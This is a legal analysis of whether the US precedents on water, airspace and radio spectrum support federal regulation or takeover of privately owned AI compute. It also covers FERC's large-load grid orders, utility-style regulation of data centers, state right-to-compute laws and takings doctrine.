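California argued for a broader reading of section 27 in a dispute over a small plant on Rock Creek, which took water out of the stream and returned it just under a mile downstream. To protect the trout in between, FERC required the plant to leave 20 cubic feet per second in the stream all year. California ordered 60 from March to June and 30 for the rest of the year, which the plant's owner said would make the project uneconomic. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for FERC in *California v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1990). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whom the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. High Court Restricts States’ Dam Controls* described as normally a strong advocate of states' rights, conceded that California's reading would have presented a close question if the issue were new. But *First Iowa* had stood for 44 years, and Congress and the industry had relied on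 it. The ruling meant that California could not require the higher flows it thought the trout needed.

The states later regained some control over river flows through the Clean Water Act, which requires a dam builder to get the state's certification that the project will meet water quality standards. In *PUD No. 1 of Jefferson County v. Washington Department of Ecology* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a state may set minimum flows as a condition of that certification. The Bureau of Land Management notes in a training document that there was no conflict with FERC in that case, because FERC had not yet acted on the license. The state could set minimum flows, which California had failed to do under another federal statute, because Congress had given it that power in the Clean Water Act.

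According to *Environmental Protection Through Federal Preemption of State Water Laws* (2011), FERC maintained that state law binds it only where its own action would otherwise amount to a taking. The article favored concurrent control, in which FERC would follow state water law unless it found an actual conflict with the Federal Power Act. The Supreme Court has been closer to FERC's position on regulation. FERC's one exception matters, though, because it implies that the owner of a private water right may be owed compensation even where the state cannot block FERC's action.

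*Federal Power Commission v. Niagara Mohawk Power Corp.* (1954) concerned whether the Federal Power Act had abolished private rights to use navigable water for power. The company ran a licensed plant at Niagara Falls and paid for the use of water rights that existed under New York law. The act required it to put part of its surplus earnings into a reserve, which would reduce the price if the government bought the plant when the license ended. The company counted its payments for the water rights as a cost, which left less for the reserve. The commission objected that the act had abolished those rights, so the company had no reason to pay for them.

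The Supreme Court sided with the company. It agreed that the servitude was superior to these rights and that Congress could use it to override them. But it required clear authorization before it would find that Congress had abolished existing state-law rights without compensation, and an act that set up a licensing system did not provide that authorization. Any loss fell on the federal government, which might one day have to pay more for the plant.

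Iowa's permit law and the water rights created by New York law both interfered with the same federal statute. The statute overrode the permit law because two governments could not both have final authority over one dam, but it left the water rights in place because the commission could license the plant without abolishing them.

### When the state says it owns the resource

States have sometimes tried to strengthen their case against a federal law by claiming to own what it regulates. In 1918 Congress restricted the hunting of migratory birds to carry out a treaty with Great Britain, which had acted on behalf of Canada. Missouri sued to stop Ray Holland, a federal game warden, from enforcing the law. It argued that the state owned the wild birds within its borders and that the Constitution left their regulation to the states.

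In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two against Missouri, which had claimed to own the wild birds within its borders. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that ownership begins with possession and that nobody possesses wild birds, since a duck in Missouri today might be a thousand miles away in a week. States could regulate hunting among their own residents, he added, but this did not exclude federal power. Missouri and its hunters received no compensation for their loss. The case is weak evidence about the commerce power, because the holding rests on the power to make treaties, and two lower federal courts had struck down an earlier bird law that had no treaty behind it. It is better evidence that a state gains little by claiming to own something it doesn't possess.

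Groundwater is a harder case for federal power because it at least sits under the state's land. Joy Sporhase and Delmer Moss owned a farm on both sides of the Nebraska-Colorado border and irrigated both parts from a well in Nebraska. Nebraska required a permit to take groundwater out of the state, and would grant one only if the other state let its groundwater into Nebraska. Colorado did not, so the farmers could not have gotten a permit, and they never applied for one. Nebraska sued to stop them, arguing that the water belonged to the public and so wasn't an article of commerce.

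In *Sporhase v. Nebraska* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down Nebraska's ban on exporting groundwater to states that did not allow exports to Nebraska, even though no federal regulation covered the water. The Court applied the rule that the Commerce Clause by itself forbids states to discriminate against interstate trade unless Congress lets them. It held that groundwater is an article of commerce because farmers use most of it to grow crops for national markets. It added that if groundwater were outside commerce, Congress could not act against the overpumping of aquifers that cross state lines. Nebraska lost part of its control over exports but could still limit pumping to conserve water. The farmers in the case could go on irrigating in Colorado if they met Nebraska's other conditions.

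The Court dismissed the ownership claim as a legal fiction. In *Toomer v. Witsell* (1948), a case about shrimp fishing, it had already described state ownership of wildlife as shorthand for the state's power to preserve and regulate an important resource. On this view, a state constitution that declares water to be "the property of the public" claims a power to regulate it, but does not make the state its owner in the way that a farmer owns a tractor.

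In *State Water Ownership and the Future of Groundwater Management*, Ayres (2022) argues that lawyers have read too much into *Sporhase*. He accepts that a state cannot use its ownership of water to defeat federal law or to win a water dispute with another state. But in his view, states have almost unlimited authority to decide what kind of property their water is under their own law, and *Sporhase* did not take that authority away.

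Labeling groundwater as state property can affect whether the state owes compensation for restricting its use. Saudi and Emirati dairy companies pump groundwater in rural Arizona to grow hay for cows in the Gulf. Ayres asks whether Arizona, if it restricted the pumping, would have to pay them for the water they could no longer use. If the state owns the groundwater, the companies never owned it and have a weaker claim. The label can also affect whether the state can prosecute water thieves and whether a polluter's insurance covers the cleanup, since such policies often exclude damage to the policyholder's own property.

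Ayres is persuasive about disputes within a state, but he concedes that Congress can regulate the aquifer under either view. The disagreement could still affect a claim against the United States, because federal courts usually look to state law to decide what a claimant owned. If the state had kept ownership of the water, a farmer might be able to claim less when a federal agency cut the supply.

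### Coal land, airspace and radio

Land is the most traditional kind of state-law property, and Congress regulates it too. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld federal rules on strip mining. The coal companies had also argued that the rules took their land. Most of Virginia's strippable coal lies under steep slopes, and the 1977 act made companies restore a mined slope to roughly its original shape. Companies had often left flat ground instead, which could be worth more than the original mountainside. The district judge agreed that the restoration requirement was a taking.

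The Supreme Court reversed, mainly because the companies had challenged the statute as a whole rather than its effect on a particular piece of land. The mere passage of the act didn't prevent all profitable use of their property, since it allowed mining to continue under conditions, though the companies had to pay to restore the land. An owner with a specific loss could still sue, and Whitney Benefits did. It owned coal in Wyoming under a type of river valley where the same act banned surface mining altogether. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld an award to the company of about $60 million, plus interest, but the ban remained in force.

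An old common-law maxim held that whoever owns the soil owns everything up to the heavens. Under that rule, every flight across the country might have been a series of trespasses. In 1926 Congress declared a public right to fly through navigable airspace, which meant the air above the minimum safe altitudes that federal regulators set. Landowners lost whatever claim they had to that air and received no compensation.

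Thomas Lee Causby and his wife had a chicken farm near an airport in Greensboro, North Carolina, which military aircraft began using in 1942. The planes passed 67 feet above the house. About 150 chickens died flying into the walls in fright, and the couple gave up the business. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court rejected the old maxim that a landowner owns everything up to the sky. But it said, relying partly on North Carolina law, that he still owns at least as much of the air as he can occupy or use. The Court held that flights so low and frequent that they directly interfered with the use of the land were a taking. The government argued that the planes had kept to an approved glide path. The Court answered that the minimum safe altitude for airliners was 500 feet by day, so a landing path at 67 feet was outside the airspace that Congress had opened to the public.

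The lower court had put the couple's loss at $2,000. The Supreme Court sent the case back for findings on exactly what right the government had acquired and for how long. The ruling did not stop the flights. Since *Causby*, the government has compensated landowners for some low flights over their property, but not for the nuisance of high ones.

State courts had started to create property rights in radio wavelengths, but Congress acted before private ownership became established. A 1912 law required broadcasters to have a license, but in 1926 a federal court held that the Secretary of Commerce had no power to stop a licensed station from changing its wavelength. Stations began to interfere with each other's broadcasts. In Chicago, the owner of WGN sued a station that had moved close to its wavelength, and in *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station* (1926) an Illinois state court ordered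 that station to move farther away. The judge reasoned that WGN had acquired a right to the wavelength by using it first and building up an audience, much as a western farmer can acquire a right to water by using it first.

Congress ended this within weeks. In December 1926 it made broadcasters sign away any claim to a wavelength before they could get a license. The Radio Act of 1927 then provided for the use of radio channels, "but not the ownership thereof", under federal licenses of limited duration, and the Communications Act of 1934 kept the same words. The owner of a station still owns the transmitter, the building and the land, mostly under state law, but may not transmit without a license.

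In *Federal Radio Commission v. Nelson Brothers* (1933), the Supreme Court let the commission reassign a radio frequency without paying the owners of the stations that had used it. Two Illinois stations, WIBO and WPCC, had shared the frequency. The commission gave it to a station in Gary, Indiana, because Illinois had more than its share of broadcasting and Indiana had less. The Court reasoned that the owners had invested knowing that federal authority came first. They kept their equipment but could no longer lawfully broadcast with it.

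Congress has since made licenses more like property in practice. The Federal Communications Commission has auctioned many of them since 1994, and companies buy and sell them for billions of dollars, subject to the commission's approval. A company that paid a great deal for a license has a strong political argument against losing it and may be able to enforce the license's terms, but under the statute it still does not own the channel.

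### Fish, tribes and irrigation water

The hardest recent disputes over payment concern Western farmers whose water a federal agency has kept in a river to protect fish. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires federal agencies to ensure that their projects don't jeopardize protected species, and the federal government runs many of the dams and canals that supply the farms. The government must also respect the water rights of Native American tribes. When Congress or the president set land aside as a reservation, courts treat that decision as also reserving enough water for the reservation's purposes, even if nobody mentioned water at the time.

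Colburn's *Don't Go in the Water* explains why few of these claims succeed. A claim against the United States for more than $10,000 normally goes to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialized court in Washington. That court must then determine what the claimant owned under state law. Much of the water is usable only because the federal government built the project that stores it, so the farmer may have a contract for water but no independent right to it. Colburn finds few cases in which federal authority denied someone a water right that was already fully established.

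The farmers' most notable win was *Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District v. United States* (2001). Between 1992 and 1994, federal agencies restricted pumping from the delta of the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers to protect two fish, the winter-run Chinook salmon and the delta smelt. Two water agencies that bought from California's state water project received less water than their contracts provided for. The Court of Federal Claims held that the government had physically taken the water. This mattered because courts nearly always require payment for a physical taking and much more rarely for a restriction on use. The judge compared the case with *Causby*, reasoning that someone who has only a right to use water has nothing left once the government stops the use. The pumping limits stayed in place, and in 2004 the government settled for $16.7 million.

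The decision has drawn serious criticism. California law forbids unreasonable uses of water, and the state holds rivers in trust for the public, so the districts may never have had a right to pump in a way that endangered the salmon. The judge declined to examine these limits because the state had not applied them to reduce the districts' rights. The contracts also protected California from liability for some shortages, and it seems odd for the federal government to owe more for a missed delivery than the state that had promised the water. In 2005 another judge of the same court, hearing claims by Klamath Basin farmers, declined to follow *Tulare* and wrote that it appeared wrong on some points and incomplete on others.

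Casitas Municipal Water District in southern California then made a similar claim. It operates a federal project on the Ventura River, and its state license lets it divert up to 107,800 acre-feet of water a year and use up to 28,500. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) To protect steelhead trout, the federal government required the district to build a fish ladder and send some of its water through the ladder. In *Casitas Municipal Water District v. United States* (2008), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the claims court, held by two to one that this could be a physical taking, because the government had made the district turn water out of a canal after diverting it, rather than just telling it to leave water in the river. The dissenting judge considered the requirement an ordinary restriction on use.

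For that stage of the case, the government had accepted that Casitas had a right to the full amounts in its license. It no longer did so when the case went back for trial. The claims court found that California law gives a right only to water that the holder puts to beneficial use, and Casitas had not yet delivered any less to its customers because of the fish ladder. The court dismissed the claim as premature, and the Federal Circuit agreed in 2013. Casitas could sue again if the ladder ever left its customers short, but until then it would not be compensated for the lost water. The favorable 2008 ruling on physical takings remains, but Casitas never received any money under it.

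The Klamath farmers' case lasted even longer. During the 2001 drought, the federal Bureau of Reclamation shut off most irrigation water from the Klamath Project, on the border of Oregon and California, to protect two species of sucker in the lake above the project and coho salmon in the river below it. The farmers sued for compensation, eventually seeking about $30 million. Oregon's supreme court advised in 2010 that they could hold an interest in the project's water under state law, even though the United States held formal title. The claims court also treated the shutoff as a physical taking, so the farmers had won two of the most difficult arguments.

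The farmers lost because Native American tribes had a better claim to the same water. Western water law mostly works by seniority, so in a dry year those with the oldest rights take their full share before anyone junior gets any. The farmers' rights dated from 1905 at the earliest. The Klamath Tribes had kept their fishing rights in an 1864 treaty, and courts date the water right that supports those fishing rights from time immemorial. Two tribes downstream in California also had senior rights. In *Baley v. United States* (2019), the Federal Circuit held that the farmers had no right to any water in 2001 until the tribes had theirs, so the government had taken nothing from the farmers.

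The farmers objected that nobody had measured the tribal rights, and that the Bureau had acted largely to comply with the Endangered Species Act. The court replied that the tribes were entitled to at least enough water to keep the fish from extinction, and that the Bureau had held back no more than that. This reasoning is convincing for water the tribes could claim, but it would not help the government in a basin with endangered fish and no senior tribal right. The unresolved arguments from *Tulare* and *Casitas* would come up again there.

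### What state title was worth

State title did not defeat federal regulation in any of these disputes. Niagara Mohawk came closest, but the Court found only that Congress had not tried to abolish the rights in question. Title mattered when a court had to decide whether the government owed the owner compensation. Hawaii law made Kuapa Pond private, so the government could not open it to the public without paying. Michigan law gave Chandler-Dunbar title to a riverbed, but that title had always been subject to federal control of navigation.

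Whether an owner is compensated depends less on the size of the loss than on whether the right was ever enforceable against the United States. The Rands family received nothing for four-fifths of the value they claimed, while the Causbys had a valid claim over a $2,000 loss. Owners on navigable rivers hold their land subject to the federal navigation servitude, and broadcasters had to give up any claim to a wavelength before they could get a license. The Causbys and Kaiser Aetna held their rights without such conditions, and the government physically used the Causbys' property and tried to open Kaiser Aetna's to the public. Owners who keep possession but lose a valuable use, as the coal companies did, have a much less certain claim to compensation.

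Congress can expand or restrict owners' claims to payment. In 1970 it chose to pay riverfront owners more than the Constitution required, and in 1927 it kept private ownership of the airwaves from developing. Congress has less room to avoid paying once a property right exists without such a federal limit. In *Kaiser Aetna*, the Court refused to treat even the navigation servitude as "a blanket exception to the Takings Clause", although the federal claim to rivers is older and stronger than almost any other.

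## Does the precedent of water and airwaves reach AI compute?

The river, airspace and radio cases support federal rules on privately owned compute, whatever title state law gives the owner. They give much less support to the government taking over compute without paying. Where owners went unpaid, it was usually because the public had an earlier claim to the water or the airwaves, and the public had no such claim to CoreWeave's GPUs before the company bought them.

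### Is compute a common-pool resource?

Economists call something a common-pool resource if it is hard to keep people from using it and each person's use leaves less for everyone else. Fisheries and groundwater basins are the usual examples. Each user gains by taking more, so the resource runs down unless the users or a government set limits. Radio spectrum roughly fits too. Anyone with a transmitter can use a frequency, and two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, although it is fully usable again once they stop.

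Compute has only one of these features. A GPU working on one training run can't work on another, so users compete for it. But an owner can easily keep people out with a locked building and passwords. Sastry and colleagues listed this excludability among the reasons why compute is convenient to govern, but it also puts compute outside the definition and makes a cluster an ordinary private good in economic terms, like a truck.

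Compute also differs from a river in that its supply can grow. Manufacturers make more chips every year, and private investors pay for them. The best reply is that supply can't grow at will, since one Dutch company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and a new grid connection can take years. That scarcity is real, but it comes from bottlenecks in manufacturing and construction, which ease as companies add capacity. Governments usually deal with bottlenecks through antitrust law, subsidies or priority orders, without claiming that the product belongs to the public.

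Compute isn't a common-pool resource, but Congress's power to regulate it never depended on that. Congress could regulate Filburn's wheat and Virginia's coal land, which weren't common-pool resources either. However, the government does lose a reason to say that owners have always held their chips subject to a public right.

Chandler-Dunbar and the broadcasters received no compensation because their rights came with a federal condition. CoreWeave accepted no such condition when it bought its chips. Its position is closer to Kaiser Aetna's, and chips lack even the marina's connection to navigable water.

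Congress could try to create a prior claim now, as it did for radio. It might require a federal license for training runs above a certain size that gives the holder no lasting right to train. A company that bought chips after the law passed would find it hard to argue that it had expected to train without limits. But Congress acted early on radio, whereas companies already own AI chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A license would also cover only training, so a developer that lost it would keep its chips and could rent them out for other work, just as the broadcasters who lost their frequency in *Nelson Brothers* kept their transmitters.

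### Treating the data center as the user

The analogy works better if the data center is compared to the irrigator rather than the river. The shared resource is then the electricity grid, the local water supply or public safety, and compute draws on it.

The electricity grid is the best candidate for a common pool. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of them. Utilities own the wires and can refuse a connection, so the wires aren't a common pool. The grid's reliability comes closer to being one, because every connected customer depends on it and any very large customer can damage it. Lawson and colleagues report that very large customers, which the industry calls "large loads", have unexpectedly dropped off the grid in Virginia and Texas in recent years, which pushes up voltage and can damage equipment. In July 2026 FERC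 ordered the body that writes reliability standards to write new ones for "computational loads". Data centers don't appear to have caused any blackouts so far.

Water fits the definition even better, at least where data centers draw on a shared aquifer. A Google data center in Council Bluffs, Iowa, uses about 980 million gallons a year, according to the South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), and two-thirds of the data centers built or in development since 2022 are in water-stressed areas. After *Sporhase*, Congress could probably regulate these withdrawals, but it has left most water law to the states. An essay published by MIT uses the public trust doctrine, under which a state holds certain waters in trust for its people, to consider how communities could get more say over data centers. That doctrine might limit how much water a site can pump, but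 it doesn't give anyone a right to the machines. A water limit could also make the grid problem worse, because cooling systems that recycle their water can raise a site's electricity demand by more than 20%, according to the South Dakota memo.

Public safety isn't a resource in the same sense, but the incentives are similar. A developer gets the profit from a powerful model, while everyone shares the risk. This is the usual argument for pollution law, which limits what a factory puts into the air without taking ownership of the factory. Applying the argument to AI requires evidence that a particular kind of training is dangerous, which is much harder to establish than the number of megawatts a site uses.

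Under this version, the government is also less likely to owe compensation. A data center company that can't get more power from the grid has probably lost nothing it owned, much as the Rands family had no claim against the United States for access to the Columbia River. A company with a signed supply contract would have a better case for compensation.

The drawback of electricity rules is that they don't distinguish between uses of power, so a 100-megawatt limit applies equally to a frontier training run and a video-streaming service. Sites can also avoid some of the rules by generating their own power. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry database in which about a quarter of planned data center capacity would do this, though very little of that generation was running by mid-2026.

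### Federal power over large loads

The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between FERC and the states. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, which are sales to companies that resell the power. The states regulate retail sales, local distribution and most matters concerning power plants. A data center usually buys power for its own use, so it is a retail customer and the state regulates the sale. But a very large site may connect directly to the high-voltage network, where FERC regulates the service. The Act doesn't mention data centers, and FERC historically did not regulate the connection of large customers.

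In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to change its approach, using a statute that lets the secretary propose rules to the agency. He argued that FERC had jurisdiction over any large load connecting directly to interstate transmission. His proposal covered sites of 20 megawatts or more and would have charged them the full cost of the grid upgrades they required. State regulators objected that it would expand federal jurisdiction and reduce their own.

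FERC's first major step was a narrower order in December 2025, which required PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service to data centers located alongside power plants. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that a data center served mostly by on-site generation could contract for less firm service, which might spare it expensive upgrades and long delays.

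On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones. In its order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC claimed exclusive authority over how operators study requests for transmission service on behalf of large loads. It proposed to define these as new commercial or industrial customers of at least 50 megawatts that connect above 69 kilovolts. The studies determine which new lines and equipment each customer makes necessary. The cost of these additions goes into transmission rates, which the Federal Power Act requires FERC to keep just and reasonable. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), when it let FERC regulate practices that directly affect wholesale rates.

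FERC also listed matters it would leave to the states, including the terms of retail sales, who may sell power to a data center, and siting. According to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, FERC expressly declined to assert any new jurisdiction over the connection of large loads but kept Wright's proposal open. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would use its full authority over transmission "if our hand is forced". Sorg and Paullin (2026) wrote in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the outcome was less than the Trump administration had wanted but put the operators on a "short leash".

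FERC enforced that boundary against a grid operator in the fall. PJM wanted to be able to curtail (temporarily cut) the supply to large loads that had not brought matching new generation. On October 9 FERC rejected most of the plan, partly because the curtailment rules intruded on state jurisdiction, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. PJM and the other operators have since filed new proposals. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes where these stood on December 1:

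- PJM would study new power plants and new large loads together in a single 12-month cycle. Customers could connect sooner if they agreed to cut their demand within five minutes when told to. A first failure would suspend the service for 120 days and a second would end it.
- The Southwest Power Pool would offer a service that cuts a customer's supply to zero whenever the local price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour.
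- ISO New England would require large loads that want firm service to bring new power supply.

The filings together do not establish a national rule, and FERC had not yet ruled on them. PJM asked for several of its changes to take effect in March 2027.

White & Case reports that the June orders direct transmission owners to require equipment, paid for by the customer, that can disconnect a large load remotely. A government that could order the operator to use this equipment could stop an AI cluster within minutes. But FERC's authority rests on rates and the reliability of transmission, so an order to disconnect a site because of the model it was training would be very hard to defend.

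The June orders also don't cover two of the country's three largest sites. Only New Carlisle, in Indiana, is in the territory of one of the six operators. Stargate's Abilene site, like CoreWeave's at Denton, is on the Texas grid, outside FERC's ordinary jurisdiction. Memphis, where Colossus 2 is, gets its grid power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, which isn't one of the six. Congress could instruct the Authority directly, though, because the federal government owns it. Either of the two Senate bills on FERC's power over large-load connections would settle the argument about jurisdiction if it became law.

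### Compute as a public utility

A government can also regulate a business because of the service it provides to the public. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois law that capped what Chicago's grain elevators could charge for storage. Much of the Midwest's grain had to pass through the city's fourteen elevators, and the nine firms that ran them agreed on prices each year. Chief Justice Morrison Waite compared the elevators to ferries, wharves and inns, whose prices English law had long regulated. He reasoned that an owner who devotes property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of that use. Justice Stephen Field dissented, arguing that this reasoning would put all property at the mercy of a legislative majority.

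For decades afterwards, courts argued about which businesses were "affected with a public interest". In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), the Court held that selling ice was an ordinary business, so Oklahoma could not make a new company prove that the market needed it. The category lost most of its constitutional importance two years later, in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). New York had set a minimum price of nine cents for a quart of milk, and a grocer, Leo Nebbia, was convicted of undercutting it by selling two quarts and a loaf of bread for 18 cents. The Court upheld his conviction 5–4. It accepted that the dairy industry was not a public utility or a monopoly, but held that a state may regulate prices in any industry if it has a reasonable purpose and the rule isn't arbitrary or discriminatory. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court let Congress set minimum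 prices for coal.

Congress therefore wouldn't need to show that compute is a public utility before regulating its price. The label matters more for policy, because of the duties that usually come with it. In the early 1900s, states gave electric companies monopolies in their territories. In return, the companies had to serve everyone there at rates a regulator approved.

In *The Battle for Land and Energy: Rethinking Data Centers as Essential Public Infrastructure* (*Texas A&M Journal of Property Law*, 2026), DiNunzio argues for applying this to data centers. She says that data centers have become essential services with traits of a natural monopoly, and that selective utility regulation would secure fair access and more sustainable use of resources. The South Dakota memo quotes her description of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as "akin to a vertically integrated monopoly", because they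 own both the infrastructure and the cloud services that depend on it. Her proposal would also help developers in one respect, because it includes tailored powers of eminent domain, the power to buy land from unwilling owners, which utilities have long used for power lines and pipelines.

Under full utility regulation, CoreWeave would have to publish its prices at Denton, get a regulator's approval for them, and rent computing time there on equal terms to any customer who could pay. It probably couldn't drop a customer or close the site without permission. The change would be bigger for a company that trains models on its own chips. SpaceXAI, for example, can currently end Anthropic's access to its Memphis sites on 90 days' notice. An open-access rule might bar SpaceXAI from doing that just to make room for its own training runs.

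Electricity regulation offers a precedent for requiring equal access. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered utilities that owned transmission lines to carry competitors' power on the same terms as their own, and to separate the staff who ran the lines from those who sold the power. The Supreme Court upheld the order in *New York v. FERC* (2002). A similar rule for compute might leave prices to the market but require Google to offer outside developers the same terms as its own AI teams. Congress would have to pass a statute to allow such a rule. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules, which treated internet providers much like common carriers, because it read existing communications statutes as not allowing them.

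The claim that AI compute is a natural monopoly is the weakest part of the case. A market is a natural monopoly if one company can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could, as with water pipes under a street. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave all sell computing time and keep building competing sites. Concentrated ownership is a reason for antitrust authorities to watch the market closely, but it doesn't show that competition is impossible. If regulators gave the present owners protected territories in return for price controls, they could create the monopoly they were worried about.

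The other main objection concerns investment. Electricity rates typically change every few years, while the capacity of the largest AI site has been doubling every seven months. A regulator might still be calculating a fair price for one generation of chips when the next arrived. Rates based on cost also tend to reward a company for spending more on equipment, and few people would want that in an industry that already spends so much. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), an antitrust case about telephone networks, the Supreme Court warned that forcing a company to share its infrastructure may reduce the incentive to build it. The Constitution also limits how low a regulator can set rates, since courts treat a rate as confiscation if it prevents investors from earning a fair return.

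These objections weaken the case for price controls more than the case for a rule against discrimination, which doesn't require calculating costs. But even an access rule could undermine a government's safety goals, because a duty to serve every customer makes it easier for more people to train large models. Common carriers have always been able to refuse dangerous cargo, and the statute could allow a similar exception, but someone would have to decide which training runs count as dangerous.

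### Right-to-compute laws

Some states have instead limited what government may do to owners of compute. Montana was the first, with Senate Bill 212 in April 2025. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that drafts model bills for mostly conservative state legislators, has published a model for other states. Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which supports these laws, list similar bills in Ohio, South Carolina and New Hampshire.

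ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* protects the private ownership and use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes. The definition covers hardware, software, algorithms, networks and almost anything else that processes information, so a GPU cluster and a home laptop get the same protection. Any restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This closely resembles strict scrutiny, the test courts apply to laws that burden fundamental rights, which governments often fail. Under *Nebbia*, by contrast, an economic rule needs only a reasonable purpose. A Montana agency that regulated the price of computing time could therefore meet the federal constitutional standard and still lose under state law.

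Under the model, compelling interests include fraud, harmful deepfakes, risk management for AI that controls critical infrastructure, and nuisances from "physical datacenter infrastructure". The last would let a town act against noise or fumes. It is less clear how the test would apply to a pause on construction like New York's. The model covers only permits that restrict the use of computational resources by their owner or the owner's invitees, and a company that hasn't built anything yet may have no resources to use.

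Barkley and Chinault argue that governments should regulate harmful conduct rather than computing capacity itself. They object to SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated AI models based partly on the computing power used to train them, because even a threshold that caught only the largest developers would make lower ones easier to introduce later. They also give the example of a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server. That is a fair objection to a low threshold, but a much weaker one to a rule for clusters that use as much electricity as a city.

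None of this binds Congress. ALEC's model act defines a government entity as a unit of state or local government and provides that nothing in it preempts federal law. A state could not exempt anyone from federal law anyway, because of the Supremacy Clause. If Congress required every cluster above 100 megawatts to register, an owner in Montana would have to register. A later state legislature could also repeal the protection, because it is an ordinary statute. An amendment to the state constitution would be harder to undo, but New Hampshire's House killed a proposal for one.

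An owner might still rely on such a law in a claim for compensation, where state law usually determines what the claimant owned. The model act describes the use of computing resources as part of the right to property. The owner could argue that Montana had added a right to compute to the owner's property rights, and that a federal ban on large training runs took it away. The argument would probably fail because the act gives a right only against state and local governments, and in *Rands* the United States did not have to pay for a right of that kind.

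## When must the government pay the owner?

The government must pay when it takes over a cluster or uses one for its own work, even for a few months. When it orders the owner to stop using the cluster, it usually owes nothing, although the owner may lose just as much money. The Fifth Amendment doesn't explain this difference, because it doesn't define "taking" property. The Supreme Court has been developing tests for that since the 1870s, and some judges have called them a mess.

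The amendment also requires a taking to be for "public use", but this rarely stops the government. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Court let a Connecticut city take homes for a private redevelopment plan. Taking compute to train a military model or supply university researchers would easily qualify.

A court first asks whether the government physically appropriated the property. If so, the government must nearly always pay. If not, the court asks whether a rule destroyed all of the property's value. Most claims fail both tests, and the court then applies a looser balancing test, under which owners usually lose.

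### Physical appropriation

A New York law required landlords to let cable television companies run cables across their buildings. Jean Loretto sued over a cable about half an inch thick on her Manhattan apartment house. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation is a taking, however small it is and however much the public benefits. The payment can also be small. The state's cable commission had set the normal fee at $1.

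Accelerators are personal property, the legal term for things other than land and buildings. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) established that the rule on physical appropriation covers such property. A federal program to support raisin prices made growers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year and 30% in the next. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the government charged them more than $680,000, including a fine. The Court held that the government could not demand the raisins without paying for them, and so could not punish the Hornes for keeping them. It accepted that a limit on sales might have cost growers just as much, but such a limit would have been ordinary regulation. A law that reserved a fifth of every large cluster's hours for federal research would resemble the raisin program, while a law that kept a fifth of every cluster idle would resemble the sales limit.

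Temporary access can also be a taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that a California regulation was a taking because it let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But the Court said governments could still require reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a license. The government would probably not have to pay for inspecting chips under a federal licensing law, but it probably would have to pay if it made CoreWeave let outside researchers run jobs on its accelerators for free.

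The answer is less clear if federal staff only log in remotely, without entering the building. The owner would argue that a machine running the government's job can't run anyone else's. A case about a paper mill at Niagara Falls, discussed below, supports this argument well.

### When a rule destroys value

David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and two years later the state banned building on them. A trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that eliminates all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless the state's property or nuisance law already prohibited that use.

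The Court remarked that personal property is different, because states have traditionally had so much control over commerce that an owner ought to know a new rule might make goods worthless. That reasoning could weaken a chip owner's claim to compensation. But the Court applied it "at least" to property whose only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. Owners earn money by using accelerators, so they could argue that the remark doesn't cover them, though the Supreme Court has never decided the point.

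A rule on AI would rarely destroy all of a cluster's value. Chips that can't legally be used to train models can still run existing models or do scientific calculations, and the building can house other machines. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court found no taking when Congress banned the sale of old artifacts made with eagle feathers, because the owners could still keep them, give them away or charge people to see them.

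Most disputes over a limit on training would therefore turn on *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The railroad that owned Grand Central Terminal had agreed to lease the space above it for an office tower of more than 50 stories, at a rent of at least $3 million a year. The city refused permission because the terminal was a landmark. The Court found no taking and named three factors for such cases:

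- the economic impact on the owner;
- how far the rule interferes with reasonable, investment-backed expectations;
- the character of the government's action, which mainly means whether it resembles a physical appropriation or a general rule that adjusts benefits and burdens across society.

The Court measured the railroad's loss against the whole property, including the terminal, which still earned money. An owner can't treat the part it is forbidden to use as separate property and then claim a total loss. The Court applied the same reasoning to time in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Regional planners had stopped nearly all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The Court refused to treat this as a total loss because the land would recover its value when the ban ended.

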